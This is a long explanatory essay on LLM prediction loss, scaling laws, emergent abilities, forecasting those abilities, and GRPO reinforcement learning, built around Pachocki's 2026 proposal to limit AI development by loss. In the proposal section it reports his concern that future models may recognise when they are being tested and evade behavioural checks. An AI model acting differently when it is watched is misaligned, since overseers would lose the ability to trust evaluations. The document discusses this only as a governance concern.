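GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues, who described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested each task with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as were practical, typically between 10 and 100. For arithmetic they wrote 2,000 random problems of each type as plain questions, such as "What is 48 plus 76?". GPT-3 got these percentages right:

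| Type of problem | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. They searched the training text for their three-digit problems in two common formats and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search could have missed problems written in other formats, but memorisation probably explains few of the correct answers. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

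The next-largest version, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time and scored below 10% on the other arithmetic tasks. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full GPT-3 scored 49.4% with examples in the prompt, no better than guessing.

### Pachocki's loss figures

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, treats these early models and the current ones as part of one line of progress. He says GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and that GPT-3 could learn from examples. From GPT-3.5 onwards he gives approximate losses on a single data set. The perplexities in this table are calculated from those losses.

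| Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, and the original ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written intermediate steps |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Later models | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model he does not name | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
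| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models | Further abilities, of a kind he cannot specify |

The data set is a snapshot of OpenAI's code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as fixed and held out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. The figures measure how well a model predicts one company's software, so they can't be compared with losses on novels or web pages, which are usually higher because prose is less repetitive than code.

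Small differences in loss per token add up over a file. For a 1,000-token file in the snapshot, the total loss would be 910 nats at GPT-4's 0.91 per token and 760 nats for a model at 0.76. The difference of 150 nats, or 216 bits, is equivalent to the second model giving the complete file a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher. A compressor that used the models' probabilities would shrink the file to about 164 bytes with GPT-4 and 137 with the second model.

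The same improvement in average loss can be spread across the file or concentrated in a few tokens. The model might have given every correct token a probability 16% higher than before, or it might have predicted 950 tokens exactly as well as before and raised the probability of the other 50 from 0.045 to 0.9. Either change lowers the total loss by 150 nats. If those 50 tokens are the ones that depend on understanding the program, the second change would matter far more to a programmer.

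Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the inherent entropy of the data, which sets a floor for the loss. The share of avoidable loss that each step removes depends heavily on that floor. If it is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of the avoidable loss, and a further fall to 0.69 would remove 44% of what remained. If the floor is 0.30, those shares are 25% and 15%. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A fixed step does become a larger share of the remaining avoidable loss as the loss nears the floor, but he gives no evidence that ability grows in proportion to that share.

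His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to test because nearly any impressive new skill would seem to confirm it, and he names no result that would count against it.

### Nearly three years of almost flat loss

The published loss curve has a long flat stretch. Zvi reads it as showing little difference between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He sees improvement resuming with GPT-5.3 and a huge gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

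The models improved greatly during the flat stretch. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a combination of leading benchmarks and GPT-5 scored 69. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1, released four weeks earlier. It also gives OpenAI's own scores on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks in 44 fields, which were 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 38.8% for GPT-5. Companies' tendency to publicise the tests on which they do well can hardly explain gains this large.

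Much of the improvement must therefore have come from another training signal, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 by training an existing model, GPT-4o, with rewards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which relays reporting by The Information. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

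GPT-4.5 is an exception. OpenAI developed it as Orion, the successor to GPT-4o, but pretraining changes that had worked in smaller models worked less well at its size, and the company was running out of high-quality web text. When OpenAI released it in early 2025, it was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, and in The Decoder's words it "barely made a mark". Zvi observes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, have similar losses. Yet GPT-5.5 was good at long programming tasks. Zvi's *GPT-5.5* relays an OpenAI employee's account of several researchers who gave the model a high-level idea in the evening and found completed experiments the next morning.

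This is not a controlled comparison. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as a new base model, so the two models differ in more than their later training, and Zvi read the values from a graph. But if loss alone determined ability, GPT-4.5 should have been much closer to GPT-5.5 in ability than it was.

Flat loss does not prove that pretraining research stopped advancing either, because developers can use a better training method to build a cheaper model with the same loss. According to Obsolete, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5.

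Pachocki's theory fits the flat stretch, since he thinks GPT-4's base model already had a latent ability to reason in steps and later training drew it out. The published figures are equally consistent with the rewards having taught the models something new, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that would distinguish the two explanations.

### Problems with the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a concern that the curve may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 per token becomes 0.96 even though the model predicts the text equally well. The flat stretch of the curve could therefore hide some real progress in pretraining, but a distortion of a few per cent could not explain why benchmark scores more than doubled.

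Zvi also says that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and the tokens were independent, the average loss would have a standard error of 0.015 nats over 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 nats over a million. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the true errors would be larger, but random error is still unlikely to have produced a fall of 0.15. The more serious risk is that a small sample of one company's code is unrepresentative, and that models improved on it for reasons that do not carry over to other text.

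Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written at length about how AI progress depends on computing power, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible. The shape matters because the steep fall in 2026 makes Pachocki's forecast urgent. Pachocki attributes that fall mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, although he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

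Microsoft has supplied the only outside measurement so far. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, announced that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's data set, which OpenAI allowed Microsoft to use. He said this loss is in the same range as that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's 2026 model. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two figures are directly comparable. For other companies, he suggested reporting loss per byte and choosing different test data.

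Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes what appears to be the same model under the name MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 80 billion are active at a time, and Microsoft pretrained it in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors. In October 2026 Microsoft had not finished the model's later training. The result offers a possible test of Pachocki's idea. If loss largely determines what later training can bring out, the finished model should come close to GPT-5.6 Sol. The test would not be fully independent, because Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's technology.

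### Whether lower loss caused the new abilities

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve them. Zvi accepts this account but points out that everything about these models tends to improve at once. A newer model usually has a lower loss, more reinforcement learning and better tools, and may also spend longer on each problem. The timing alone cannot show which of these changes enabled the model to solve the problems.

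Researchers could separate the causes by giving two base models with different losses the same later training and the same time per problem. OpenAI could run that experiment but has not published one. It did roughly the opposite with GPT-4o and o1, keeping loss about the same and changing the later training, and ability rose sharply.

Cybersecurity has the same difficulty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its models flaws in the Firefox browser to turn into working attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained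 Mythos Preview to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

If that account is right, the hacking skill is an untargeted ability, though the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that training targeted it indirectly. Anthropic trains its models extensively on programming, and finding a mistake in a program to repair it is also part of an attacker's work. Anthropic gave no loss figures, and developers usually train reasoning and autonomy with rewards, so its explanation only partly supports the idea that lower prediction loss produces hacking skill.

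### Low loss and wrong answers

A model can have a very low loss on a text and still get the important part wrong. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* contrasts Pachocki's proposal with the view of Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. Petar Veličković and colleagues proved one form of this in January 2026, in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. If a transformer's internal numbers stay within fixed bounds and it predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, then there is another sequence that it predicts incorrectly even though that sequence has a very low perplexity under the same model.

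The proof relies on continuity, meaning that changing a small part of a very long input changes the model's output only slightly. Suppose a model reliably copies a list of 10,000 1s. Changing a single 1 in the middle to a 0 makes a list so similar to the old one that the model may still predict 1 at every position. If it gives the 0 a probability of 0.0001, the loss on that token is 9.21 nats. That adds only 0.0009 to the average loss over the list, which stays almost perfect even though the copy is wrong.

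Veličković and colleagues also showed that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. On ten yes-or-no questions, one model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets nine right with an average loss of 0.55 nats. Another might give the right answer a probability of 0.95 on eight questions and 0.3 on the other two, so it gets only eight right but has a lower average loss of 0.28 nats.

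These results are mathematically sound, but they prove only that such cases exist, not that they are common in a large and varied data set. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would also be hard to produce through confidence alone. The results matter more when two models have nearly equal losses, as Microsoft's model and GPT-5.6 Sol do. A difference of 0.01 between such models is weak evidence of which one gives more correct answers.

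### The proposal to limit development by loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to support an agreement among AI companies. He argues that AI could soon speed up research on pretraining. Deep learning depends on experiments more than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, so he thinks a sudden run of discoveries is conceivable as early as 2027. Lower loss would then bring new abilities faster than researchers could learn to supervise them. He also expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be better at recognising when somebody is testing them, and he expects the main methods for checking their behaviour to work less well.

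He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by loss and other quantities, that none of them will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He gave no value for the first limit and no date, as PYMNTS notes.

Several people who want AI companies to slow down welcomed the idea. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called perplexity a natural quantity to track and base limits on. A colleague of hers who posts as Tenobrus was unsure it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power as a basis for limits, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on loss would cover those gains.

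Zvi thinks comparisons between companies can wait, and that how quickly loss falls within each company's own family of models matters most at first. He called on Anthropic to publish its figures, but acknowledged that it might be unable to before 14 December 2026, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of specific abilities, but in Zvi's view it has not named a concrete alternative measure.

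Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Companies would therefore have to choose a limit such as 0.70 without knowing which abilities appear above or below it. That could still be a reasonable precaution, just as engineers set a conservative load limit for a bridge whose exact strength they don't know. Limiting only loss has a larger problem, because a company could stop at the agreed loss and keep improving its models with rewards, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

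## How a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden ability

A limit on loss would be easier to choose if abilities changed as gradually as loss does. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, text and computing power, and researchers can estimate much of that curve from smaller models. But some skills seem to appear suddenly. With examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions, while the second-largest solved fewer than 10%. Researchers have proposed several explanations and disagree about whether such jumps happen inside the model or only in its score.

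### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model had enough text and training time, its loss depended on its number of weights, N, through a simple formula:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This gives a loss of 2.30 nats for 1.5 billion weights and 2.19 for 3 billion. Each doubling of the number of weights multiplies the loss by 0.95, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. Similar formulas hold for the amount of text and for computing power. The exponent for computing power is only 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. These curves are called power laws, and the one for model size held over six orders of magnitude. In the formula, loss keeps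 falling towards zero, but Kaplan and colleagues recognised that actual loss must level off before reaching zero.

They advised developers to spend extra computing power mainly on larger models. With ten times as much, a developer should train a model with 5.5 times as many weights on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models. Their formula has three terms:

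L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the entropy of the text, which no model can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants A, B, α and β to their results and concluded that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

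Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a standard rule. The best ratio hardly changes with computing power because α and β are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. If both are 0.35, doubling the weights and the tokens together removes just over a fifth of the avoidable loss. Hoffmann and colleagues said they disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues partly because the earlier team had used one training length and schedule for every model, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

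The smooth curve also depends on careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs on models with 4 million to 268 million weights, with varied settings such as the size of each gradient step. With four combinations of settings at each model size, no law relating loss to size was visible. With 64 combinations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models tolerate poor settings better, so poor tuning can make a small model look worse than it is.

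According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), nobody has a settled explanation for why loss follows a power law. The formulas describe only the average loss over all tokens, which can fall smoothly while particular skills change unevenly.

### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 0.80 finishes correctly 0.80¹⁰ of the time, which is 11%. At 0.90 per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 0.98 it succeeds 82% of the time. If the model draws each step from its own probabilities, the loss per step is minus the logarithm of the accuracy:

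| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (nats) | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% | About 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |

The success rate on the whole task is e to the power of minus the total loss over its steps. Halving the loss per step therefore replaces the success rate with its square root, so a rate of 1% becomes 10%, and halving the loss again makes it 32%. Each step improves only gradually, but a user who tries the model before and after these two improvements would probably say it had learned a new skill.

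The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model cannot correct them. A model that checks its work will do better than the calculation predicts. If mistakes are concentrated in the harder problems, the model solves the easier ones early and its overall score rises more gradually.

GPT-3's arithmetic scores show that accumulated mistakes are only part of the explanation. If we count one step per digit, its score of 80.4% on three-digit addition implies 93% accuracy per step. At that accuracy it should have solved about 70% of five-digit additions, but it solved 9.3%, which implies only about 62% per step. Each digit must also have been harder to get right in longer sums, perhaps because of the carrying mistakes that Brown and colleagues noticed.

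A change in how people use a model can also produce a jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The jump came from the prompting rather than from model size, because written steps let the model do several easy calculations instead of one hard one.

### All-or-nothing scores

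Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities in 2022 by collecting published results for several model families, including GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, and plotting test accuracy against model size on a logarithmic scale. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises their results as showing that accuracy on arithmetic, translation, reasoning and word-meaning tasks rose in steps or steep S-shaped curves, where a smooth power law might have been expected. Wei and colleagues did not settle on a mechanism.

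Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rules had created many of these jumps. A typical test gives one point for an exactly correct answer and nothing for a near miss. They argued mathematically that such a rule can make smooth improvement look like a jump. When they replotted results with continuous measures, such as the loss on the correct answer, they found mostly smooth curves. They allowed that some real jumps might remain.

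Suppose a question has four options, and the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. A small model gives the right option 0.24 and the most likely wrong option 0.27, while a slightly larger model gives them 0.28 and 0.25. The score on that question goes from 0 to 1, although the loss on the right option falls only from 1.43 to 1.27 nats. If the questions in a test are similar, many of them will go from wrong to right at about the same model size.

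Plotting computing power on a logarithmic scale can exaggerate the effect. If a score rises in proportion to computing power, reaching 1% at one unit, 10% at ten and 100% at a hundred, an ordinary chart shows a straight line. On a chart where each step to the right means ten times as much computing, the score stays near the bottom and then shoots up. The same scale can make slow progress look faster. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a straight line on it means costs are growing exponentially.

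Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested whether jumps disappear when the score is continuous. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying the model size and the random starting point, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Researchers usually train only one model per size, so they would probably see a jump and could easily mistake luck for a threshold in model size.

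They then replaced the exact-match score with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously. The two groups remained, so exact-match scoring had not created them.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Zhao and colleagues reset part of the network at random 80 times and continued training each copy on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of a version with 500 million weights scored close to zero. At 10%, one group stayed close to zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. A version three times as large consistently scored about 25% or higher on the same mixture. The groups differed largely in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment shows that learning a test's format can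 suddenly improve the score, but not that knowledge or reasoning arrives in jumps.

### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

Average loss can fall smoothly even when a model learns each skill suddenly, if it learns many skills at different times. Eric Michaud and colleagues developed this idea in their quantization model, which treats what a network learns as a long list of separate skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. The network learns them roughly in order of how much they reduce the loss, which depends largely on how often they help to predict a token.

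Many sudden jumps in ability can add up to a smooth fall in loss. Suppose the most useful skill matters for 1/2 of all tokens, the next for 1/6, the next for 1/12, and the kth for 1/(k × (k + 1)), and each skill saves one nat on the tokens that need it. A network with the first n skills then has exactly 1/(n + 1) nats of avoidable loss left, which is 0.1 nats after 9 skills and 0.01 after 99. This is close to a power law in n. When the network learns the 100th skill, its average loss falls by only about 0.0001 nats, too little to see on a chart, but its score on a test of that skill alone would jump from zero to perfect.

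Real losses fall much more slowly than in this example. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of weights, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 would imply that the usefulness of the kth skill shrinks only as 1/k^1.076. Rare skills would then contribute a good deal in total, even though each contributes almost nothing.

Some evidence suggests that language models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order, as Xia, Artetxe and colleagues concluded in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022). They studied saved versions of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights and were trained on the same text. Tokens whose loss had stopped changing early in a smaller model's training, mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation, had also stopped changing in larger models. The smaller models were still improving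 on tokens that the largest model had finished learning.

But they saw only gradual change. The quantization model can account for that too, because they mostly measured averages over many tokens or questions, which would hide jumps that happen at different times. This makes the model hard to test with averages, so a proper test needs to follow one skill in one network.

### Abrupt changes during training

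Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the length of the words it produced, the number of correct and incorrect words, and the variety of its vocabulary. Early in training, these measures shifted together as fragments gave way to real words, with no unusual change in the loss curve. Hong and Hong took this as evidence of a reorganisation inside the network. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so steady gains in accuracy per letter could explain part of the change. A model with 80% accuracy per letter would spell 33% of five-letter words correctly, and one with 95% accuracy would spell 77% correctly.

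*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size. In one task, the prompt contained a sequence of numbers and then most of the same sequence again, and the model had to give the next number. For each run, the researchers looked for the first saved version that got it right. Some of the smaller models never did. All the models with 160 million weights or more succeeded, but at different points in training, and larger ones succeeded earlier on average. The probability a model gave to the correct number stayed very small until it succeeded, then jumped between two successive saved versions.

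To find out what had changed, the researchers next examined the attention patterns, which determine which parts of the earlier text each attention head draws on. They copied the patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the version that had just succeeded into the version just before it, and left everything else alone. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier version could already do most of the necessary computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

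An artificial task showed why those places can be hard to find. A small transformer received 16 random binary digits and had to produce 16 more. Each new digit depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular earlier digits was odd or even. A network that finds only two of the three digits gains nothing, because the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the loss stays at 0.69 nats. In ordinary addition, by contrast, each partial rule lowers the loss. In the artificial task, the loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped each time the network found the right places to look for one output digit. When Baherwani and colleagues steered the network's attention towards the correct positions, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

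### Jumps in the score and jumps in the model

Much of the dispute between Wei's and Schaeffer's teams is about measurement. Whether a chart shows a jump depends on the scoring rule, the scale, the number of model sizes tested, and the number of questions averaged into each score. Researchers could settle most such cases by testing more sizes and publishing the probability each model gives to the correct answer.

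The remaining dispute is about the models themselves. In Zhao and colleagues' work, runs still split into successes and failures when scored on a continuous scale. Baherwani and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by transplanting the component it lacked. The choice of metric can't explain the transplant result, but that result comes from small models and very simple tasks. Nobody has shown that abilities such as finding software flaws depend on so few components.

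The cause of a jump may not matter much to a user. A program that completes a ten-step job 11% of the time is nearly useless, and one that completes it 82% of the time may be worth paying for, even if each step improved gradually. The cause matters far more for forecasting, because if the chance of completing each step improves smoothly, researchers can measure it in weak models and extend the trend.

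### Forecasting from loss

Xia and colleagues found that when the training text stays the same, loss is a good guide to how well models learn from examples in the prompt. They tested saved versions of the OPT models on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two examples in each prompt. Models with the same perplexity, which is calculated from loss, scored about equally well whatever their size, so perplexity predicted scores better than size or computing power did. On six of the tasks, scores had seemed to jump between finished models of different sizes, but they rose smoothly when the researchers followed individual models through training.

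Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their finding covers only one family of models and only multiple-choice questions. They also found that a forecast from small models can get the direction of change wrong. For some grammatical but nonsensical text, loss fell throughout the smallest model's training. In larger models, it fell at first but then rose as they learned to give such text a lower probability.

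*On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) compared models trained on different collections of text and found that perplexity did not strongly predict how well they learned from examples. A model trained on blogs had the lowest perplexity and the best results, but another model did relatively well despite a high perplexity. During the training of a single model, however, perplexity and learning from examples improved together.

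The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on a later result that, when the pretraining text is fixed, models with the same perplexity have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. This supports using loss to compare models trained on the same data, but OpenAI almost certainly changed its training text between GPT-3.5 and its latest models. The result also doesn't show which abilities to expect at a loss that no model has reached.

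Forecasts of scores on individual tasks have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how these scores depend on pretraining loss. The scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

### Forecasting from the training budget

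Some researchers predict loss from the training budget and then predict a test score from the loss, which combines the errors of both steps. In December 2025, researchers at Apple tried a more direct method. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted test accuracy Q to the amount of computing C used in pretraining:

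−ln Q = A/C^α

The constants A and α vary by benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0. As an illustration, if α is 0.5 and accuracy is 1% at some starting budget, the formula predicts 23% at ten times that budget, 63% at a hundred times and 86% at a thousand times. The curve is smooth, but the model seems to acquire the ability within the first tenfold increase. The many-step calculation gives the same formula if the loss per step falls as a power of the budget.

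Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion weights and tested them on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less computing and predicted the accuracy of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, but it was 5.6 points for GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic problems.

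These forecasts are good, but they cover a fairly short range and apply to skills that have already started to show. The researchers used only runs that scored at least five points above random guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. In the illustration above, a model with a tenth of the starting budget would get about one question in two million right, so it would almost always score zero on a test of a thousand questions. The hardest part of the problem is predicting when a skill will start, which can't be done from a series of zeros.

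### Forecasting a skill before it shows

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict a skill that a model did not yet have, copying repeated sequences. This skill depends on induction heads, which rely on a component that records the previous token at each position. Howe used the appearance of that component as a warning sign.

He trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random starting points. They learned to copy after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, and the warning component appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training run. The models developed this component in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy. A rule based on the overall training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the jump was already starting.

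Howe also checked the warning for false alarms by training 15 more models that could not learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The warning gave no false alarms. He then fixed his prediction rule before applying it once to new models. The predicted time range included the time when the skill actually appeared for all ten models of a wider design, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

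He also looked for ways to break the rule. In a language where knowing the previous token is useful for other reasons, the warning component appeared in all ten models that were unable to learn copying. He removed these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in copying. When he halved the size of each gradient step, the delay between the warning and the skill grew 2.3 times, so a fixed delay of 975 steps no longer worked. A proportional rule, in which copying appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came, did better and held for all five models in another test with new settings.

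This is the most careful test of its kind described here, and reporting the failures makes the successes more believable. But one researcher ran it on very small models, and others need to repeat it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before Howe's paper, says researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make sudden abilities easier to forecast.

Even if the method works in larger models, a developer must already know which skill to look for and which internal component comes before it. Researchers know this for copying, because they have studied induction heads for years, but not for the further abilities that Pachocki expects as loss falls.

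## How a test score becomes a training reward

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their prediction loss hardly changed. The most likely cause is that OpenAI had started to reward models for correct answers on the kinds of problems that developers had mostly used to test finished models. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI has released few details about its method, so the best public account comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that published its own method along with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

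### One training step

In the earlier example, a model wrote sixteen solutions to an algebra problem, and the four with the right answer got a reward of 1. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A short program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with the stored answer. The update then makes the four successes more probable and the twelve failures less probable. In DeepSeek's main experiment, each step covered 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 512 in total.

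Developers had already been using reinforcement learning to make chat assistants helpful, but with rewards based on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and that model's score served as the reward. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that collecting such preferences is expensive, and that verifiable rewards only suit tasks with a known answer or a reliable test.

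### The GRPO formula

DeepSeek's update rule is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Its researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The rule first converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the other attempts at the same problem:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With 4 correct attempts out of 16, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The same reward of 1 is worth more on a problem that the model usually fails:

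| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the standard deviation is zero. Programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

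The advantages then enter the quantity that training tries to increase. For each token in an attempt, let ρ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. Training raises the average, over tokens and attempts, of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the formula gives no further credit once a token in a correct attempt has become 20% more probable, or a token in a wrong attempt has become 20% less probable. This stops one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. DeepSeek used a much looser limit when it trained R1, setting ε to 10, because lower values prevented the model from learning from many tokens.

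D is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. If q is a token's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the new weights, the penalty is q − ln q − 1. It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.31 when the new weights give the token half its former probability. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could drift far from its starting point over a full run.

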